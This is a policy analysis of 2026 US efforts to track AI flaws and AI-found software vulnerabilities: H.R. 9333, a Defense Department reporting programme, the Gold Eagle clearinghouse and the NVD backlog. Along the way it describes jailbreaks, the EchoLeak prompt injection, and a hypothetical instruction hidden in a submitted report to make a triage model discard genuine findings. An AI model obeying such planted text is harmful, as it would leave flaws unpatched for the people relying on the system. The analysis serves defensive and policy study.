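
Ross and Beyer introduced another bill on 18 June 2026 with a new Republican partner, Jeff Hurd of Colorado. The stated purpose of the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a programme for voluntarily reporting AI flaws, and for detecting and monitoring them faster. The bill's official description does not mention the NVD.

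### What NIST would do under H.R. 9333

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9333 on 25 June 2026 and replaced its text with a substitute that Ross offered. According to the committee's record, members adopted the substitute by voice vote and then approved the bill 29 to 0. The committee approved three other AI bills 35 to 0 in the same session, and some accounts mistakenly give that count for H.R. 9333. The record lists no further amendments to the bill, so the substitute is the text that the committee sent to the House.

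Most of the programme consists of meetings and standards. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would consult CISA and "seek to convene" companies, academics, non-profits, standards bodies and agencies. The group would first agree on vocabulary, and the substitute lists nine terms for it to consider defining, including "vulnerabilities", "failure modes", "adverse events" and "catastrophes". It would also sort flaws into security-related and safety-related categories, and set criteria for which flaws people may submit to the national database.

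This vocabulary could be useful in itself. The CVE Program's AI specialists could not agree in 2025 on which cases deserved an ID, and companies' policies use the same words for different things. But NIST would have to get agreement from groups that have already failed to agree, and the bill gives it no power to impose a definition if they fail again.

Under H.R. 9333, NIST would also support the development of ways to prioritise repairs, which "may include measures of severity or risk". CVSS, the usual severity score, works badly for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's draft alternative covers only cyber misuse. Because the measures are optional, NIST could develop its own scale, endorse another organisation's, or do neither.

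The remaining standards work covers faster detection of flaws, a common machine-readable reporting format, and norms for disclosure, including when a flaw should be made public. The bill leaves that last question to the participants and sets no deadline like Project Zero's 90 days.

The bill's firmest requirement is that NIST develop a system for voluntary reporting, collection and tracking, or pay another organisation to develop it through a cooperative agreement. The system must include either a new national database of AI flaws or an existing database modified to hold them, whichever NIST chooses. Universities, non-profit research institutions or groups of them could run the system in NIST's place, but companies could not. Carnegie Mellon, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, would qualify, and MITRE probably would too.

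If NIST modified the NVD, AI flaws would appear in a source that security teams already consult, with product names that their scanners can read. But the NVD is built around CVE records, and under the CVE rules a behaviour with no security impact is not a vulnerability, so NIST would need another way to add records of biased output, bad advice and most jailbreaks.

A new database could have fields suited to AI, such as the access route and the success rate over many attempts, and could record a universal jailbreak as one flaw affecting several companies. But it would start empty, with no scanners using it and no federal deadlines attached to its entries. The bill requires NIST to consider how well the system would work with existing standards. A database that listed the CVE ID for any flaw that has one, and kept its own records for the rest, would meet that requirement and avoid some duplication.

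*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee, describes a programme that would collect and track security incidents as well as flaws. Under the substitute, however, NIST would only bring together the same kinds of participants to consider a process for tracking incidents, draft definitions and guidelines, and judge whether tracking would be useful and cost-effective. This provision is almost unchanged from H.R. 9720, but it drops the word "substantial", so the study would include minor incidents.

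Within three years of the bill becoming law, NIST would report to Congress on the meetings, the infrastructure and possible ways to share information about flaws and incidents. The bill sets no earlier deadline for opening the database.

### Testing the definition of an AI flaw

H.R. 9333 defines an artificial intelligence flaw as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy". The policy must concern the safety or security of using an AI system, or its "other undesirable effects". A flaw need not involve malicious intent or related harm.

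This wording almost certainly comes from the researchers who have campaigned for better flaw reporting, since it matches the definition in Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI study nearly phrase for phrase. Part of it is older. The CVE rules also use "conditions or behaviours" and "an explicit or implicit security policy" to define a vulnerability. The main change is that the policy no longer has to be about security.

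That change settles several cases that are difficult under the CVE Program's rules. A universal jailbreak counts as a flaw because it lets users break the developer's published rules about what the model may produce, whether or not a trained refusal is a security control. The bill also has no equivalent of the CVE Program's exception for "inherently imperfect detection".

EchoLeak also counts because an implicit policy is enough, even though few businesses have a written rule that their office assistant must not send files to strangers. A chatbot that gives an honest user dangerous medical advice counts if someone has a policy, written or not, against it. Racial bias in a medical imaging system would be included as an undesirable effect.

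Ordinary bugs in AI products also meet the definition. The code injection flaw in Google's Gemini CLI allowed a breach of security policy in an AI system, so it could appear in the new database as well as in the CVE list. A memory error that Google's Big Sleep finds in a video library would not meet the definition, because the library is not an AI system. However, if an AI agent violated its operator's rules by using that error to break into a computer, whatever led the agent to do so would be a flaw.

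The word "policy" is a bigger problem for the definition, which does not specify whose policy counts. If one developer forbids its model to give drug dosages and another allows it, the same answer to the same question would be evidence of a flaw in the first model but ordinary behaviour in the second. A bank might also forbid its chatbot to discuss tax, although the developer of the underlying model has no objection. If the bank's rule counts, the fault may lie in how the bank set up the chatbot, and a report to the developer would achieve little.

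A developer could also reduce its number of flaws by writing fewer rules. The reference to implicit policies limits this, since users expect certain things of any product. But people also implicitly expect a chatbot to tell the truth, and every model sometimes makes false statements. By this standard every model has a flaw, and a single wrong answer would be evidence of it.

Cattell and Ghosh dealt with this by requiring a statistical standard, judged against the developer's description of the model's purpose. H.R. 9333 sets no threshold for how often a failure must occur or how severe it must be. Read literally, it may even cover normal abilities, since a model's skill at writing persuasive emails is a condition that allows someone to break the developer's rule against fraud. Google had this kind of case in mind when it argued that abuse is often inherent to a product's features.

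NIST could solve much of this without changing the definition, because the bill separates what counts as a flaw from what the database should contain. The participants in NIST's meetings will write the criteria for submitting a flaw, and could require a minimum success rate, a statement of whose policy the model broke, or evidence that the problem affects more than one user. A wide definition also helps people reporting flaws, who often cannot tell whether a problem is a security matter. The definition is workable if the criteria are strict, but it is too vague to run a database on if the participants cannot agree on criteria.

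### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 9333 would not require anyone to report or fix a flaw. A developer could read about a serious flaw in its own model in the national database and do nothing. Federal agencies would not have to act either, because the deadlines in CISA's directive BOD 26-04 depend on CVE IDs and the bill does not connect the database to the CVE system. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents.

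Two smaller omissions could matter as much in practice. NIST would have no duty to pass a report on to the developer, although *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) identified poor distribution as one of the main problems. It found that many researchers either do not report flaws or tell only one of the companies affected. NIST would also not have to give each flaw a unique identifier, the feature that makes the CVE list useful. S. 4230 did require one for incidents. NIST could choose to do both, and a sensible design would include them.

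H.R. 9333 also does not specify who would decide whether a reported flaw is real. It refers to criteria for flaws "to be considered for inclusion", but leaves open whether NIST, the university running the database or a panel of experts would apply them. Under S. 4230, the director of NIST would have judged whether each incident was serious enough to include. H.R. 9333 does not state a right of reply for a company that thinks a report about its model is wrong.

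Companies would get no protection from lawsuits over what they report, and no promise of confidentiality. If a company reported its own flaw, a customer's lawyer might later use the report against it. S. 4230 was a little better on confidentiality. It would have required NIST to preserve the confidentiality of "any affected party" and remove the names of those affected unless they agreed otherwise, but it did not define an affected party, which could mean the victim, the company or both. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would provide only some of the missing protection, because it probably does not cover reports of biased output.

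Outside researchers would have no protection either. A person who reported a jailbreak to NIST could still lose their account with the developer or face a claim under anti-hacking law. H.R. 9333 includes the standard report and part of the coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed, but not their legal protections or bounties for people who report flaws.

Finally, the bill provides no money. It also drops the clause in H.R. 9720 that made the work depend on funding, which makes the instruction stronger on paper. NIST would have to run the programme from its existing budget, though it is already too stretched to add detail to most CVE records. With no new money and no deadline before a three-year report, NIST can be expected to start with the meetings and put off the database.

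### The case for the programme, and the objections

The sponsors compare their programme with the NVD, which Rep. Deborah Ross's office describes as an authoritative source that organisations around the world rely on. Her office presents the bill as a way for NIST to create similar processes for AI flaws. Hurd argues that finding flaws before attackers use them will strengthen trust in AI and support innovation. Beyer emphasises a central mechanism that would allow "timely and coordinated action".

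The comparison with the NVD is partly misleading, because hardly anyone reports a flaw to the NVD, where NIST adds detail to existing CVE records. Under H.R. 9333, NIST or its partner would take in reports directly, which requires people who can handle sensitive details, check strangers' evidence and deal with companies that dispute it. NIST's experience with the NVD would help with the database, but much less with handling reports.

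Industry groups supported the 2024 bills, and most of their reasons still apply. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, liked the emphasis on voluntary standards, according to Warner's office. IBM praised the decision to build on existing mechanisms and said Congress should make sure they had enough money. The software industry association SIIA called H.R. 9720 an important step for AI security and accountability. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger regulation, supported S. 4230, arguing that developers have a lot to learn from each other about safety and should start sharing what they know.

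That last argument depends on developers taking part, which is doubtful. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no public channel for vulnerability reports, and that few of the policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them. A company that turns away such reports about its own model is unlikely to volunteer them to the government, especially without confidentiality. Voluntary systems work when participants gain something from them. Vendors take part in the CVE Program partly because their customers expect it. Large customers could demand the same for AI flaws, but this would take time.

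Outside researchers would probably supply many of the early reports, since a national database could give them public credit and a way around an unresponsive company. Their reports would need more checking, and many could be near-duplicates. A small staff could soon have more records than it can process, as the NVD's analysts do.

Another objection is that the programme would add a thirteenth channel to the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared. The common format in H.R. 9333 makes this less serious, because the other channels could use it too. FLARE-AI already has such a format, and if NIST adopted it or something close to it, a finder could send the same report to the developer, the CERT Coordination Center and the national database. If NIST instead spent two years designing its own format, the finder would have one more form to fill in.

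The programme would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which have no common federal record, and for harmful failures that involve no attacker. Companies are also least willing to accept reports of these flaws. For prompt injections in named products, a federal database would mostly repeat the CVE list. The bill would allow NIST to start with flaws that affect several developers, which would keep the number of records manageable and avoid competing with an existing system.

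The parties did not disagree over the bill in committee. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked amendments on other subjects, such as young people's exposure to AI, but she welcomed all ten AI bills that passed that day. She hoped the House would take them up before the end of the Congress, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).

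According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte, who helped write the larger draft from which the package came, called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the pieces could be combined into a single bill for a vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, as the two 2024 bills did. If H.R. 9333 lapses, Ross would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

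### A reporting programme inside the Defense Department

The defence bill takes a narrower approach. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year, and members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a Department of Defense AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program in section 1501 of its draft for the fiscal 2027 Act. The section would make the programme permanent law by amending title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces.

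The department would report, track, analyse and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk, the version that the House passed covers problems at every stage, from developing and testing AI systems to buying, deploying and operating them. In its alert on the May draft, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein called the programme the first of its kind. The firm noted that the draft provided for "protected disclosures", a term that federal law usually applies to whistleblowers, but left other details vague.

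This programme would cover national security systems, which CISA's patching directive does not cover and the instruction on AI vulnerabilities in Executive Order 14306 did not. It would also include repair. The Defense Department can take its own systems out of service, retrain them or limit what they can reach, whereas NIST has no authority over the companies whose flaws it would record under H.R. 9333. To change a model bought from a company, the department would still depend on the developer and the terms of its contract.

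The protected disclosures fill one of the gaps in H.R. 9333, at least for people inside the department. A soldier or contractor who notices an AI system behaving dangerously may have more to fear from a superior than from a lawsuit. It is unclear how far the protection would extend, and it may not help an academic who finds a flaw in a commercial model that the military uses.

A programme of this kind could also keep useful information from people outside the military, which increasingly uses the same commercial models as the public. If military testers found a jailbreak in one of these models and the department did not report it to the developer, NIST or the CVE Program, the flaw could remain unfixed for ordinary users while the military worked around it.

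The House passed the defence bill, including the AI programme, on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk reports a vote of 219 to 206 and names the members who crossed party lines, so its count is probably more reliable than the 216 to 212 in Riley's article on the threat-sharing law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had sent its own version to the full Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). On 14 July a motion to begin debate on that version failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to overall spending.

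The two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text when Congress returned after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the bill and the defence budget together, Defense Daily reported in *Kaine*. On 5 December, Congress was still arguing over the budget and over provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The AI programme is not part of these disputes, but it can become law this year only if negotiators keep it in the final text and both chambers pass that text.

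## The federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds

While the bills on flaws in AI systems were pending in Congress, the executive branch built a programme for ordinary software flaws that AI systems find. It launched six weeks after the presidential order.

AI systems had suddenly become much better at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to the 40 members of Project Glasswing, its early-access group. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then ran CISA's vulnerability response branch, told a conference days after the release that AI tools had brought the field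 to "a turning point".

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that wished to join. According to the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the clearinghouse is to find and validate flaws, coordinate scanning so that participants do not all search the same code, and organise repairs, including the distribution of patches. The Treasury consults the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House.

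The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that officials said closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws. The officials mainly emphasised open-source software, which runs in much critical infrastructure and often depends on volunteers. The government did not name the participating companies, but Anthropic had promised to join, according to Cybersecurity Dive. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, has also said it is involved.

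### From report to patch

CISA was already using VINCE when Gold Eagle launched, although some of the launch coverage described it as newly built for Gold Eagle. According to a CISA release of 14 August, Gold Eagle is software that takes in "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", validates it and removes duplicates before the cases reach VINCE.

Suppose an AI system finds a memory error in an open-source library that many programs use to open images. CISA's analysts used to handle such a report largely by hand, as slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) show. An analyst searched the CVE list, old cases and earlier publications to check whether the flaw was new. The analyst then opened a case, put the researcher in touch with the vendor and asked the vendor to confirm the claim. A laboratory was available to assess the technical impact.

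According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE. However, the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) that the system was not available for public use, and WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) tells the organisation's members to apply by email to take part. These accounts are compatible if anyone can report flaws but membership in Gold Eagle, which includes a share in the scanning, requires an application. CISA asks people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE directly.

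*Validation and priority.* Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). For the image library, the natural test is to open the finder's sample file and see whether the program fails as described. The government has published very little about how the software distinguishes real flaws from mistaken reports.

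Several companies can use similar models to check the same library and find the same error within days. Merging the duplicate reports leaves the library's maintainer with only one to read.

According to ExecutiveGov, a report that meets CISA's disclosure requirements opens a case in VINCE. The usual procedure then applies. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the finder.

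Patch distribution is the vaguest step. The library's maintainer still writes the fix. Gold Eagle is meant to deliver validated information faster to vendors, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Organisations such as WaterISAC can then alert their members. Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a patch, and SC Media describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism.

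The White House announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The government does not appear to have published a count of cases handled or patches issued, so people outside the programme cannot yet tell whether it has sped up any patches. On 28 October, Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, told a conference that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, MeriTalk reported.

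### AI companies as issuers of CVE IDs

Gold Eagle sorts reports of flaws, but the flaws still need identifiers from the CVE Program. An AI company that finds flaws in thousands of other people's products strains the CVE Program, whose procedures were designed for far fewer discoveries. In response, the programme is piloting "AI Researcher" CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which allows leading AI companies to issue IDs for flaws their models discover. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review, after which the programme may extend, change or drop it.

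The pilot requires reproducible evidence and human validation, and it also limits when an AI company may issue an ID. If the software's supplier is itself a CNA, the supplier decides whether to issue one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that one unless its terms make this impossible. Otherwise, the AI company tells the supplier that it can choose its own CNA. The AI company may issue the ID and publish the record after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

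Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains an image library at weekends. The pilot also requires companies to notify suppliers before publishing and to avoid needlessly exposing flaws that have no fix, but it gives no guidance on how these duties fit with the 72-hour rule. A careful company would wait at least 72 hours before issuing an ID and withhold the details until a patch exists.

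The programme's other conditions give the AI companies some of the repair work. They should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has asked not to receive any, and answer reasonable questions about alternatives. They should not issue an ID when the only vulnerable installation would be unsupported and of no practical importance. They should also look first at critical software, unresponsive suppliers and products that no supplier CNA covers.

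Cerkovnik, who had pressed AI companies to take part, was preparing to leave CISA by October, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What people in the field reported

The CVE Program heard from people doing this work at its online forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026. In a live poll, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. They identified triage, deciding which reports are real and urgent, as the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout. Others saw no meaningful change. About half the respondents took in or validated reports, so the poll drew heavily on the people with the most reason to complain, and its organisers called it a beta test. The CVE Program notes are therefore a good guide to the kinds of problems AI is causing, but not to how common they are.

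Participants wrote that obviously poor AI-written reports were disappearing and that mistaken ones now looked professional, which made them harder to spot. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described submissions with fabricated evidence and exaggerated severity. He said that models give more useful severity scores when they answer each CVSS question separately than when they produce a number directly. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies find flaws internally and then receive reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later.

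Some speakers were less worried. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", argued that the CVE list exists to name flaws and that a longer list mostly means more organisations are looking. Chris Nims of Capital One reported that about 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. His engineers could spend longer debating whether a flaw was exploitable than fixing it.

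Researchers at the forum were generally happier with automation than the maintainers and customers who receive their findings. AI has made flaws easy to find, but someone else still has to confirm each flaw, repair it and get the repair installed.

### The sceptics and CISA's answer

This imbalance was the main objection to Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argued that identifying bugs had never been the bottleneck. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* cites Anthropic's own disclosure dashboard, where she counted 97 patched bugs out of nearly 1,600 valid ones. She also writes that the dashboard froze at 27 fixes on 22 May, which is hard to reconcile with the 97, but either figure is a small fraction of the total. Justin Beals of the compliance firm Strike Graph made the same point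 about critical infrastructure in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. He said that better-ranked advice does not make defenders work faster when they cannot keep up with their backlog.

In August, Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists about the clearinghouse's different jobs. Moussouris saw little value in the plan to coordinate scanning, since researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like, though it might stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's work. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

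The forum participants who were overwhelmed by false reports would disagree with Lorenc, though he may be right about companies that run Mythos themselves with experienced staff. An intake open to anyone will also attract false reports, so automated validation is useful there. Three industry programmes overlap with Gold Eagle: Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted it to rebuild CISA instead.

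Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for hackers, who could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. A central body cannot set one patching order that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Companies may also hesitate to contribute. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection contributors would receive, which matters most for flaws that have no fix yet. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has extended only temporarily.

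The critics were more positive about the last step. Lorenc thought the government had an important part to play in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Federal agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs target, and could use that knowledge to advise a utility on which patches to install first. Moussouris also thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if it validated reports before they reached maintainers. She wanted the government to measure repair rates before and after the launch, so that people could judge the result.

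CISA replied that Gold Eagle supplements existing work rather than replacing it. Its officials do not expect anyone to fix every flaw. Acting director Nick Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. Gazlay went further in October, saying that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He wanted proof that a flaw was exploitable before telling anyone to act, and urged agencies to concentrate on systems open to the internet and flaws that attackers are known to have used.

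This fits the evidence that attackers use only a small share of published flaws. But Gazlay's team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only knock a service offline, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. If a model can do that, a flaw that an agency safely ignored in the spring may not be safe to ignore in the autumn, and the sorting has to be repeated as models improve. Nims's experience suggests another approach, fixing whatever is easy to fix without debating it first. That works for a bank that writes and deploys its own code, but not for a water utility that has to wait for a supplier.

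### Whether a flaw in an AI model can enter

Section 2(d) of the order on Gold Eagle covers "software vulnerabilities", a term it does not define, and does not repeat the "AI" in the clearinghouse's title. Executive Order 14306 had used the phrase "AI software vulnerabilities" a year earlier, so the drafters had wording available to indicate flaws in AI systems. CISA's phrase "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" likewise describes how people produce the reports. Gold Eagle's name and publicity could still easily give the impression that it handles flaws in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it more broadly than the order does, as a place to centralise information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats".

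Section 3 of the order covers AI models and bars any mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to measure how good a model is at cyberattacks, and developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle leaves this process unchanged. Section 3 is about what attackers could do with a model. Government testers might find a jailbreak while measuring this, but the section gives them no procedure for recording it or warning other developers.

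The clearinghouse can take in ordinary bugs in AI products without difficulty. Langflow's missing login check, for example, was clearly a software vulnerability, and an AI system could have found it as easily as a person.

A prompt injection in a named product can probably also enter the clearinghouse through VINCE, because CISA may receive reports of anything that meets the broad statutory definition of a security vulnerability and relates to critical infrastructure. EchoLeak would qualify if an operator of such infrastructure used Copilot. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle's software would sort the report sensibly.

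The clearinghouse has no clear basis for accepting a report of a jailbreak that affects only the model. It would have to treat the model's trained refusals as a security control, or the model itself as software with a vulnerability, and neither the order nor CISA's public guidance does so. Flaws that involve no attacker, such as bad medical advice to an honest user, fall outside the programme.

The clearinghouse has no evident place for jailbreaks, which is odd because the government appears to have treated one as serious enough to withdraw a product just before the launch. The Record describes a June order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos offline for some weeks, apparently because of the same jailbreak that led to the export controls on Fable 5.

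### What an extension would require

CISA could admit prompt injections in named products to the clearinghouse just by publishing guidance that it accepts them. For jailbreaks, a safer route would be a formal statement from the Treasury and CISA that "software vulnerabilities" includes weaknesses in AI models, or a short amendment to the order.

The report form would need fields suited to AI models, and FLARE-AI could supply most of the design. Validation is harder. An analyst can check the image library with just a copy of it, but checking a jailbreak on a hosted model requires an account, the developer's permission, and enough attempts to estimate a success rate before the developer changes the model. Section 3 already lets developers give agencies access to unreleased models, and three of the agencies involved also take part in Gold Eagle. But that access comes with nondisclosure terms,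 so testers might be unable to pass what they learn to VINCE.

Removing duplicates would also work differently. Two reports of a memory error match if they lead to the same faulty code, but jailbreaks with entirely different wording may exploit the same weakness. Staff would have to group reports by technique, perhaps using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and some of the groupings would be arguable.

VINCE has an advantage at the disclosure stage because it can include several vendors in one private case, which the finder of a universal jailbreak needs. The companies could compare defences before anyone published the method. Afterwards there would often be no patch to distribute, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, but Gold Eagle could send operators other advice, such as cutting an assistant off from outside email.

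The strongest argument against this is that CERT/CC would have to review jailbreaks of uncertain consequence in the same queue as flaws that let attackers take over servers, and Moussouris already doubts that it has enough analysts. A sensible first stage would accept only prompt injections that let an outsider take data or run code, and jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Biased output and bad advice need different expertise, and a database like the one in H.R. 9333 would suit them better.

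Gold Eagle also has its own reason to understand prompt injection, since its AI front end reads text sent in by strangers. Someone could hide an instruction in a report telling the model to mark the report as a duplicate or to rate a rival's genuine finding as harmless. Galinkin warned the July forum that people can manipulate the models used for triage. An attacker who knew of a flaw and wanted it to stay unpatched would have a strong motive to try. Regular human checks on a sample of rejected reports would catch some of these attempts but would take up analysts' time.

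## Money, staff and backlog in the existing programmes

Gold Eagle will send more flaws to the CVE Program and NIST, which were both under strain before it opened. If the existing programmes cannot keep up with flaws in ordinary software, they may be unable to handle flaws in AI systems as well. But a new programme for AI flaws might have to take its money and analysts from the same agencies.

### How many flaws arrive, and how many NIST can process

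Submissions to the CVE list rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before, according to NIST. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the year's total was more than 67,000 by 18 September, and that the tracking site CVEForecast.org expected 96,000 by the end of December. The total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November. These figures imply about 260 new CVEs a day until mid-September and more than 500 a day over the next two months.

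NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, or about 115 a day. That was 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but less than a quarter of the autumn rate. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist who used to manage the NVD, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

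CISA attributes part of the pressure to AI tools that find flaws. These tools probably explain the recent acceleration better than the earlier growth, most of which came before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos in April 2026.

### What NIST set aside in April 2026

Since 15 April NIST has prioritised three groups of flaws: those that have been exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software". It labels the rest "Lowest Priority". It also moved every backlogged CVE published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and promised only to consider those records as resources allow. NIST did not give a total for these records in its announcement, but the backlog exceeded 27,000 at the end of 2025.

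Whether a flaw in an AI library gets a full record now depends largely on who uses the library. The list of critical software in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) has no category for AI and covers libraries only in specific cases. Langflow's missing login check would still get priority because attackers exploited it. EchoLeak probably would too, if federal agencies use Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's kit for building AI agents, is less likely to get priority unless a federal agency uses the kit or attackers exploit the flaw. A library popular with start-ups could miss all three criteria even if thousands of products contained it.

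A low-priority record will usually still have a severity score from the vendor or CISA, but it is more likely to lack the machine-readable list of affected products. CISA stopped writing those lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, and NIST is now the only government source. Without the list, a scanner may not connect a flawed AI library to the machines that run it. A developer can still read the affected versions in the CVE record, as with Amazon's kit.

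Gaps in the database also affect people who never use it. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post from the researchers' advocacy group Disclose.io, points out that FedRAMP assessments, payment-card security scans and procurement checklists all draw on NVD data. Auditors may still list a flaw as open after a company has fixed it, or may miss the flaw entirely.

Open-source AI libraries have one legal advantage, a federal statute that requires NIST to "assign severity metrics" to flaws in open-source software. NIST's lawyers cited this duty on 23 April, eight days after the agency cut back its own scoring. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits NIST, replied that the statute does not require NIST to calculate a score. On that reading, the statute gives AI libraries little that their maintainers could not provide themselves.

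### How the NVD fell behind

The Department of Commerce inspector general's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the start of the backlog to a lapsed contract. NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment, and only small businesses could win the contract. A larger company bought the contractor in January 2021, and NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor. They had no replacement when the contract ran out in February 2024, and processing almost stopped. The new contract began in May, but NIST did not have a fully trained team until November.

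NIST promised to clear the backlog in its National Vulnerability Database by the end of September 2024. This required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else would have processed only 5,300 a month. The backlog was about 13,000 at the start of that summer and had more than doubled by the end of 2025. Managers had no strategic plan for the database and continued to give the analysts other work.

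Money was short as well. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million towards the NVD in fiscal 2023, about half the database's funding, and nothing in 2024. The inspector general reports that the division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more. NIST's lawyers call this unfair, saying the division did request money, in a period when NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million, and received one-time sums of $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Those sums replaced little more than half of what CISA had been paying each year. Both accounts may be accurate if the request came late, since NIST's leadership did not transfer extra money until more than a month after processing stopped.

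CISA started its own enrichment service, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. It hired the same contractor as NIST, and the agencies did not coordinate. By the end of 2025 they had duplicated each other's work on a flaw at least 21,000 times, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief who now works for the security company runZero, wrote in *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026) that having two agencies do the work may be "a good hedge", because both have had funding scares. The waste was small for a database that had about $7.6 million in 2023, and Vulnrichment kept publishing while NIST's team was still in training.

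NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a strategic plan, a target date for clearing the backlog and coordination with CISA. Its lawyers still rejected the evaluation as incomplete, arguing that it should have mentioned the rise of AI, which coincided with the lapse. But AI could not have caused the lapse, and the backlog began when processing stopped.

### The CVE Program's funding and CISA's staff

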